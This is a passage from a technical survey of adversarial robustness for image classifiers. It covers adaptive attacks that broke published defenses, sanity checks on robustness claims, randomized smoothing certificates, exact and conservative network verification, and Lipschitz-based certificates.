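Here t is a random transformation of the picture, and t₁ to tₙ are separate draws. Xie and colleagues had defended an ImageNet classifier by randomly resizing and padding each picture. The strongest attack they tested left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging over the draws reduced accuracy to 0%. A random model can give a wrong label by chance, so Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

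They examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradients being useless to the attacker. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, including Mądry's, used adversarial training (training on attacked pictures), and the attacks could not push them below their claimed accuracy.

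One of the seven results later had to be corrected. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that the attackers had tested a faulty copy of Dhillon's defense, which randomly switches off parts of a network and averages the output over many runs. Carlini, who wrote the copy, had left out the averaging. The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version. Dhillon and Carlini then tried a new attack that ran pictures through the defended network but took gradients from the undefended one, and accuracy fell to 0.1% at the same bound. So a fixed set isn't quite enough to settle a dispute, because both sides must also test the same model. Dhillon and Carlini could find the error only because both teams had released their code.

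### Sanity checks that need epsilon

A reader can often spot a failed attack from the reported numbers alone. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking these numbers against facts that must hold for any classifier, several of which depend on ε.

Every change allowed at ε = 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. If measured robust accuracy does rise, the search at the larger bound missed counterexamples that the search at the smaller bound found.

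An attack with an l-infinity bound of 0.5 should reduce a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 10% or less. Color values run from 0 to 1, so each is within 0.5 of middle gray, and the attacker can turn every test image into the same gray square. The model must give all the squares the same label, which is correct for 10% of them because the test set is divided equally among ten labels. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is faulty.

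The third check is that a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters, should do at least as well as a black-box attacker, who doesn't. RobustBench's reliability flag is based on the same reasoning. Both attackers must search the same perturbation set, since a black-box attack with a larger ε might win for that reason alone. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its developers' own paper. A black-box attack, using adversarial images computed on a different network, cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

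Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could pass every item on their checklist. The checks can discredit an evaluation, but passing them doesn't show that the model is robust.

### Defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

Almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had made robustness claims reliable. They attacked thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, most of which had already faced adaptive attacks by their own developers, and showed that all thirteen were substantially less robust than claimed. They contacted every team before publishing, and all but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

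One of the thirteen defenses, by Verma and Swami, is based on error-correcting codes. Each label has a codeword, a row of ones and zeros, and each network in a group learns to predict one digit of the codeword. The defended model returns the label whose codeword is closest to the group's combined output. Because the networks learn different tasks, a change to the input that fools one should leave most of the others correct.

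Verma and Swami reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. They argued that this steep drop was evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because the gray-square argument rules out 40% accuracy at a bound of 0.5, and they looked for the fault in the code. Each network's raw score passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The code then took a logarithm, converted the results to probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of a raw score of 20, for instance, rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient vanishes as it did in Atzmon's network.

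They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a loss that works directly on raw scores, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels, ran each search from five random starting points, and kept any counterexample they found, even if the search later moved away from it. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Some of the other attacks were even simpler. Another group of networks had a reported accuracy of 48% at a bound of 0.01, which its developers had measured with ten-step searches. Tripling the step size lowered that to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second kind of search reduced it to zero. A defense that blends each picture with random others kept some of its accuracy, falling from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly what its underlying network scored without the blending.

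Breaking the thirteen defenses required no new techniques. Many of the defenders had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit their own defense. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### Did the formal set help?

An agreed perturbation set didn't stop people from publishing false claims. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Carlini said the field had produced over nine thousand papers in ten years, with very limited progress. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" of new defenses and new breaks.

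The formally defined perturbation set made false robustness claims detectable. SABRE, a defense accepted at a top security conference in 2024, is a good test of this because its reviewers missed the false claim. SABRE filters each picture before a robust network classifies it. Its developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. They also reported about 93% accuracy at a bound of 0.5, which is impossible. On a speech dataset, they reported higher accuracy under attack (up to 95.68%) than without one (83.57%). In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images from the SABRE paper, and it identified both problems.

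The cause was a line of test code that used BPDA unnecessarily, replacing a good gradient with a poor one. With that line fixed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The developers revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each revision with another one-line edit, once on the day of its release. In the final version, following the gradient raised accuracy to 100%, so he negated the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

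SABRE's developers also told him that they had meant it to resist only the attacks in their paper. Such a narrow claim is almost impossible to refute, but it is of little use to anyone whose attacker can try something else.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the formal set. In the same talk, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense works, and that he didn't think anyone could do so for a language model. This is one expert's judgment, and images have another advantage because gradient search works much better on pixels than on words. But he also pointed out that language model researchers lack a definition of failure, which image researchers get from the original label.

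The refutations also showed which approach held up. Adversarial training survived the 2018 study, and the leaders on RobustBench still build on it.

### Refutations in 2025 and 2026

After correcting their bug, the attackers of "ensemble everything everywhere" worked with a second team to attack the defense again. The defense feeds a network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, then combines the predictions from many of its layers with an unusual voting rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024, corrected February 2025) shows how accuracy at 8/255 fell as the two teams improved the attack. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs on 100 test pictures.

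| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Same, computed on a copy with a plain average as voting rule | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Same, with averaging over randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with further tuning and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Combined with the second team's attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

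They thank Fort for finding the original bug, and they now save the altered pictures to a file and check them with a separate program. Fort had measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model. He also has an objection that measuring δ cannot settle. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled his model within the bound, along with a short list of labels, and most people chose the same wrong label as the model. Two pictures are weak evidence, but they are consistent with what Bartoldson's team found on CIFAR-10.

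Several other recent cases concern purifiers, which try to clean a picture before it is classified. Many use a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise step by step, so they combine randomness with a very long computation. The developers of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of about 46.84%, from an attack that used full gradients and averaged over the randomness. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on a diffusion purifier at 8/255. Accuracy was 69% under the first, whose gradients were no more useful than random noise, and averaged 28.1% under the second, which worked.

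In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered images to defeat one purifier, then tested the same images on eight others, two of them from 2025. The images fooled the defended classifier 80.4% of the time on average. Three of the eight purifiers are simple filters or JPEG compression, which are easy targets and may raise the average. The perturbation bound was 4/255, so each image that fooled the classifier is also a counterexample to a robustness claim at 8/255.

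*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) breaks a different kind of defense, AAA-sine, which distorts the model's output scores to mislead attackers who see only those scores. AAA-sine's developers had claimed that it would resist adaptive attacks, but an attack that switches between lowering and raising the reported loss when it stops making progress cut accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Some defenders now publish damaging results about their own work. *DIGN* (2026) and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) both include adaptive attacks, with very different outcomes. *Backdoor as Probe* adds a detector for altered pictures to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An attack designed to also evade the detector lowered ImageNet accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. Giving more weight to evasion raised accuracy to 34.7% because it diverted the search from causing errors, so the defense should be judged by the lowest figure,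 27.2%.

*DIGN*, a noise-based defense, kept about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both of the adaptive attacks its developers tried. This was close to its AutoAttack result, and the developers take the similarity as further evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues called a similar pattern in the picture-blending defense a red flag, because an attacker who knows the defense should usually do much better than one who doesn't. Outsiders can settle which interpretation is right for DIGN by attacking the model.

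Someone has to re-evaluate each defense, though, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper did so for every ten that proposed defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could do this work. Its team collected 211 varied defense papers with public code, but could get the code running for only 46. In March 2025 their best agent succeeded on 21% of the real defenses. Models have become much better at programming since then, so that figure is probably out of date.

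## Certified radii from randomized smoothing

An attack can refute a robustness claim, but establishing one requires a certificate, a proof that no allowed change to the input alters the output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to produce certificates for networks of any size. They use the network to build a second classifier, without analyzing the network's internals, and their proof applies only to the second classifier.

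The original network is the base classifier, f. To classify a picture x, add random noise to every color value, run f on the noisy copy, repeat this many times with fresh noise, and return the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, which means that each value gets an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\left(f(x+\eta)=c\right),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

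where η is the noise and c ranges over the labels. Despite the random noise, g gives every picture a definite label in principle, because each label has a definite probability under the noise and g(x) is the label with the highest one. Only a tester's estimate of these probabilities is random.

Lécuyer and colleagues had proposed smoothing as a provable defense, and Li and colleagues had improved the guarantee, but both proved smaller radii than the method allows. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the votes.

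### The theorem

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that g returns the same label for x + δ as for x whenever the l2 norm of δ is below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(0.8) is 0.788, so Φ⁻¹(0.788) is 0.8. The certified radius R grows with the noise level and with the winning label's lead. The theorem holds for any f, and it still holds if a tester replaces p_A with a lower number and p_B with a higher one.

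The two-input classifier from the earlier sections labels (a, b) by the sign of the score 3a − 4b, which is 2 at the point (2, 1). Noise with σ = 0.5 in each input gives the score a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, because the weight vector (3, −4) has length 5. The label stays "plus" unless the noise lowers the score by more than 2, or 0.8 standard deviations. So p_A = Φ(0.8) = 0.788 and p_B = 0.212, and the formula gives R = 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.4. This is exactly the distance from the point to the line where the label changes.

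### Why the worst case is linear

With two labels, the original winner A also wins at x + δ if it gets more than half of the votes there. The only known fact about f is that A gets a share p_A of the votes at x. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the base classifier that gives A this share at x and the smallest possible share at x + δ. If A still wins with that classifier, it wins with every classifier that gives it the share p_A at x, including f.

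The worst classifier gives label A to points that are common among the noisy copies of x but rare among the noisy copies of x + δ. That way, it reaches the required share at x while keeping as few votes as possible after the shift. At a point z, the density of the second group divided by that of the first is

$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_{x}(z)}=\exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^{2}}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}}\right)$$

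This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore gives label A to everything up to some distance in that direction and the other label to everything beyond, which makes it a linear classifier with a boundary perpendicular to δ. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

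For A to have probability p_A at x, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Shifting the picture by δ moves it straight toward the boundary, which leaves A with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when the length of δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is the radius in the theorem.

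The classifier in the running example is linear, so it is an example of the worst case. Moving (2, 1) by 0.3 straight toward the line cuts the share of "plus" votes from 78.8% to 57.9%. Moving it by 0.4 puts it on the line, at (1.76, 1.32), where the vote is tied.

With other base classifiers, the smoothed classifier can be far more robust than the formula indicates. Suppose f takes one number and returns "minus" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "plus" everywhere else. With σ = 1, noisy copies of 0 land in the "plus" region 54% of the time, and copies of any other number do so more often. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "plus" everywhere, and no perturbation can change its label, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1 at 0.

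### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for p_A using a method that overshoots the true value with probability at most α. They set α to 0.001.
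4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, return no answer.

The procedure assumes that the runner-up has all the remaining probability, which makes the certified radius smaller than the full formula would give when several labels share that probability. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.27 and the simplified one gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that a single runner-up usually has most of the remaining probability, so the difference is normally small.

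In the running example, about 78,800 of the 100,000 copies would get the label "plus". The lower limit for p_A would be about 0.784, and the certified radius would be 0.393 instead of 0.4. With 1,000 copies and the same share of votes, the radius would be about 0.33.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. A label with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so after a unanimous vote the lower limit is the p for which pⁿ = α:

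$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, the largest possible certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9. This holds even if f gives every image the same label, which makes the true radius infinite. Ten times as many samples would raise the maximum only to about 2.2.

### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues ran certification on 500 ImageNet test images at three noise levels. The table gives the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier labeled correctly with a certified radius larger than the radius in the column heading.

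| σ | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Ceiling on radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 | 3.8 |

At the time, no certification method other than smoothing worked on ImageNet. An earlier version of smoothing by Lécuyer and colleagues had reached 16% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

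More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognize. An ordinary network does very badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Later teams instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, often a diffusion model like those in the purifiers that attackers keep breaking. The certificate doesn't depend on how well the denoiser resists attack, because the theorem holds for any base classifier f, including a denoiser and classifier combined. A poor denoiser only lowers the winning class's share of the vote.

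A denoiser sometimes turns a very noisy picture into a picture of something else. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) leaves such pictures out when fine-tuning the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead search for noise that the denoiser handles badly and train the classifier on the results. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) uses no separate denoiser and trains one network to represent noisier and less noisy copies of a picture similarly.

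In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each image. The original proof needs the same σ throughout the ball, since otherwise an attacker could change the noise by changing the image. They therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities are added together. They also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

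| Work | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, 2024 | 71.9% | 60.1% | |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | |

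Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures at all three radii, but they certified only 100 images. With so few images, a score of 74% is compatible with a true figure from about 65% to 82%, so it doesn't clearly beat the 71.9% measured on 1,000 images. The improvement at radius 3.0, from 12% to 29%, is too large for the choice of images to explain.

Sun and colleagues' figures are lower partly because they wanted a single model that does reasonably well at every radius. Their baseline with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies more pictures than their own model at radius 0.5 (64.4%) and 1.0 (52.4%), but none at 2.0. Fixing σ at 1.0 gives 24.0% at radius 2.0 but only 47.8% at 0.5. Their own model gets 17.0% at 2.0, between the two baselines.

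### The noise determines the set

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the theorem can't be improved without knowing more about f. For any change δ longer than R, some base classifier, such as the linear one from the proof, has the same vote probabilities at x but a different smoothed label at x + δ. If a tester knows only the votes, the changes they can certify therefore form exactly an l2 ball. In attacks and leaderboards, models are evaluated on a set agreed in advance, whereas with smoothing the shape of the set follows from the noise the tester chooses.

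Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, list the certificates that come with other kinds of noise. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives a bound on the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. They also allow a different noise level σᵢ for each input value. With Gaussian noise and two labels, the certified changes are then those with

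$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^{2}}\le\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

which is a stretched ball, longest in the directions with the most noise. In the running example, noise of 0.5 on a and 1.0 on b lowers p_A to 0.68. The certified set around (2, 1) is an ellipse that reaches 0.23 in the direction of a and 0.47 in the direction of b, and it just touches the line where the label changes. A change of 0.45 in b alone lies inside this ellipse but outside the circle of radius 0.4 that even noise certifies. But the largest circle that fits inside the ellipse has a radius of only 0.23, so uneven noise is worse for anyone who needs an ordinary l2 guarantee.

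All of these results depend on being able to add noise to the input and on knowing exactly how the distribution of noisy copies shifts when the input changes. Color values meet both conditions, but words have no obvious equivalent of adding 0.1, so statistical bounds for language models need a different basis.

### The l-infinity norm

Most robustness results concern l-infinity bounds, where Gaussian smoothing does poorly. If each of an input's d values changes by ε, the l2 length of the change is ε√d. An l2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an l-infinity bound of only R/√d.

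A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l2 certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover every l-infinity perturbation of size 8/255. Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model certifies 8.83% of images at radius 1.75, while the leading model on RobustBench correctly classifies 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The networks differ, and the first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy while the second is an upper bound, but the gap shows how little of the measured l-infinity robustness smoothing can confirm.

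ImageNet pictures usually have 150,528 values, so even a radius of 3.0 allows all of them to change at once by only about two steps out of 255. Covering the leaderboard's bound of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, well above the ceiling of 3.8 for σ = 1.0.

Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the l2 radius, because a classifier can halve the noise by averaging each block of four pixels. But √d also doubles, so the l-infinity bound, which is the l2 radius divided by √d, doesn't change.

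Using a different noise distribution doesn't easily solve the problem. Hong and colleagues list a distribution whose l-infinity radius has no √d in its formula, but the noise it adds to each value grows with d. If both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 per value on ImageNet and the winning label gets 99.9% of the votes, Gaussian noise certifies a change of about one color step per value, while the other noise certifies about a hundredth of a step.

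### False certificates

With α = 0.001, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, so certifying 10,000 pictures could produce about ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects a test score for these false certificates. Their measured certified accuracy was 49% on 500 pictures, and the formula gives a true certified accuracy of at least 48% on those pictures, with 99.9% confidence.

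*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this error rate is too high where security requires an absolute guarantee, and that lowering it takes many more samples. It proposes deterministic certificates instead. But after a unanimous vote, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the samples needed for the same radius. With the original 100,000 samples and σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.91 to 1.82. The chance of error never reaches zero, though, so smoothing can't be used where an absolute guarantee is required.

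A valid certificate also doesn't guarantee that a deployed system will give an answer. The system has to estimate the vote again, and Cohen and colleagues have it abstain when the result is too close. On unaltered ImageNet test pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies per picture and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker can make the vote close while staying inside the certified ball. Moving the running example by 0.39 leaves "plus" with 50.8% of the votes, a lead too small to distinguish reliably from a tie with 100 copies.

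### The cost of voting

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the full validation set of 50,000 pictures would take more than 1,500 hours at that speed. Newer methods vary widely in speed. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* reports that one diffusion-based method took 52 minutes per picture to certify 64.6% of pictures at radius 0.5. The paper's own smaller network certified 62.6% in six seconds per picture, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

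Park and colleagues replace the vote with a prediction from a second network, which they train to estimate the vote shares from the clean picture in one run. They then measure on separate pictures how far the network tends to overestimate the winning share, and subtract a safety margin from every later estimate. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampled version, and after about 100,000 pictures the method has saved as much computation as the training used. But the guarantee is weaker. It holds with high probability for new pictures drawn from the same source as those used to set the margin, and a picture that an attacker has altered doesn't come from that source.

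*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder et al., 2026) reduces the time to certify an ImageNet picture from about 123 seconds to 10.8. It approximates how noise would affect the network's output, then samples from the approximation instead of running the network on noisy copies. For a network trained without noise, the paper reports certified accuracy of 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1.0. But the theorem applies to the network's actual votes on noisy copies. In the same comparison, standard sampling for a network trained without noise certifies only 0.2% of pictures at radius 0.5, and labels only 0.4% correctly with no attack. Given that gap, the 58.2% probably describes the approximation rather than certifying the smoothed network.

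## Verifying a network over a whole set of inputs

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's votes on noisy copies of an input, so a small chance of error always remains. Verification works from the network's weights and computes what the outputs can be for every input in a region at once. A verification problem consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a condition Y on outputs. The property holds if

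$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for all } x\in X$$

When we verify a network's robustness on a picture, X is the set of all allowed versions of the picture, and Y is the set of outputs that give the correct label the highest logit. The definition does not require X to be a ball or to contain pictures.

An exact method, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A conservative method computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be too wide. If the whole range satisfies Y, the property holds. If part of the range violates Y, the method returns "unknown", because the network may never produce the outputs in that part. A conservative method can therefore fail to prove a true property, but it never proves a false one. Many verifiers combine the two methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen,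 Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one called PyRAT. Its output ranges are always conservative, but for a common type of network it keeps refining them and would eventually determine whether any given property holds.

### Why exact verification is hard

Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that compute relu(s) = max(0, s). A ReLU is active when s is positive, and passes s on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If every ReLU's state were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which standard software can check quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a solver may have to check them all. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear problems.

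Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and for this clause compute

$$1-\mathrm{relu}\big(1-(a+b+(1-c))\big)$$

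A clause scores 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, because the inner sum is then at least 1 and the ReLU outputs 0, and it scores 0 if all three are false. The network adds the scores of all m clauses, and the property to verify is that the total stays below m. A counterexample to this property is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof of the property shows that the puzzle has no solution.

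Network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction needs extra ReLUs to exclude those values. For instance, x − relu(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the property can be defined to cover only inputs for which this expression is zero. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

This result concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU constraints. It then repairs the ReLUs whose values violate those constraints, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when repairs keep failing. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) identifies this delay in splitting as the key idea. Earlier specialized tools had handled only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20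 units. Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, and the number of nested splits stayed well below 300.

### Interval bounds

The simplest conservative method follows ranges through the network. Take a small network with one input s between −2 and 2:

$$y=\mathrm{relu}(s)-\mathrm{relu}(s-1)+0.5$$

Suppose the label is "plus" whenever y is above zero. Over this range, relu(s) lies between 0 and 2, and relu(s − 1) lies between 0 and 1. These ranges allow y to be as low as 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the method can't confirm the label.

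The true minimum is 0.5. The interval calculation combined relu(s) = 0, which requires s to be at most 0, with relu(s − 1) = 1, which requires s to be 2. It treated the two ReLUs as independent although they share an input. Cutting the range at 0 and 1, where the ReLUs switch on, removes most of the error:

| Range of s | relu(s) | relu(s − 1) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
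| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The lower bound is 0.5 on all three pieces, so y is at least 0.5 everywhere and the label is always "plus". The upper bound on the last piece is still too high, since y is 1.5 throughout that piece, but the property doesn't depend on the upper bound.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

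Tighter bounds usually need fewer cuts. Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. If s ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

$$\alpha s\;\le\;\mathrm{relu}(s)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1}$$

These bounds keep track of s, so errors from different ReLUs can partly cancel. In the example, relu(s) is at least αs. The input to the other ReLU, s − 1, ranges from −3 to 1, so relu(s − 1) is at most (s + 2)/4. Together these give

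$$y\;\ge\;\alpha s-\frac{s+2}{4}+0.5\;=\;\left(\alpha-\tfrac14\right)s$$

The lower bound on y depends strongly on α. With α = 1 it is −1.5, worse than the interval bound. With α = 0 it is −0.5, the same as the interval bound, and with α = 1/4 it is 0.

A lower bound of 0 does not quite prove that y is positive, so the range of s needs to be split. Below s = 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0.5. From 0 to 2, relu(s) equals s and relu(s − 1) is at most s/2, so y is at least s/2 + 0.5. Splitting at 0 therefore proves that y is at least 0.5 everywhere. With interval bounds, the same split would still leave a lower bound of −0.5 between 0 and 2.

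Verifiers automate this process as branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the whole region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the condition, the region is finished.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, either at some input value or at the point where one ReLU switches.
4. Repeat for each part until every part is finished, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

With enough time and splits, this method is exact for ReLU networks, because only linear problems remain once every ReLU's state is known. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, from a team based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works this way. It tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent and uses its β component to include the information from each split in the bounds. It runs on graphics cards, so it can compute the bounds quickly.

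### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

A cheaper approach is to bound how fast the output can change. If a score f never changes by more than K times the l2 length of the change to the input, K is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. A classifier that uses the sign of f then keeps its label within a certified radius of

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

For the two-input classifier at the point (2, 1), this gives 2/5 = 0.4, again the exact distance to the boundary.

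The usual way to get K for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the product can be far too large. The one-input network above first turns s into the pair (s, s − 1), which stretches distances by √2. The ReLUs don't increase distances, and the final subtraction can stretch them by another √2. The product is 2, although y never changes faster than s does. At s = 1, where y is 1.5, this overestimate halves the certified radius from 1.5 to 0.75. Overestimates multiply across layers, so if each of 30 layers contributed one of 10%, K would be 17 times too large.

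One solution is to build the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any lengths, so each such layer has a constant of exactly 1. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training had required a lot of computation for large networks. *LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, updates each matrix by a small rotation, approximates that rotation with a few matrix multiplications, and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. To combine information from different parts of a picture, the network shifts some of its internal values one position horizontally or vertically, which also preserves lengths.

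This allowed networks of 1 and 2 billion parameters. The table compares their ImageNet accuracies, in percent, with those of two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet. The team trained separate versions for the two radii, so each radius has its own clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Clean (36/255 version) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (radius 1 version) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
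| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet, with extra synthetic pictures | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | | |
| *LipNeXt* | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| *LipNeXt* | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

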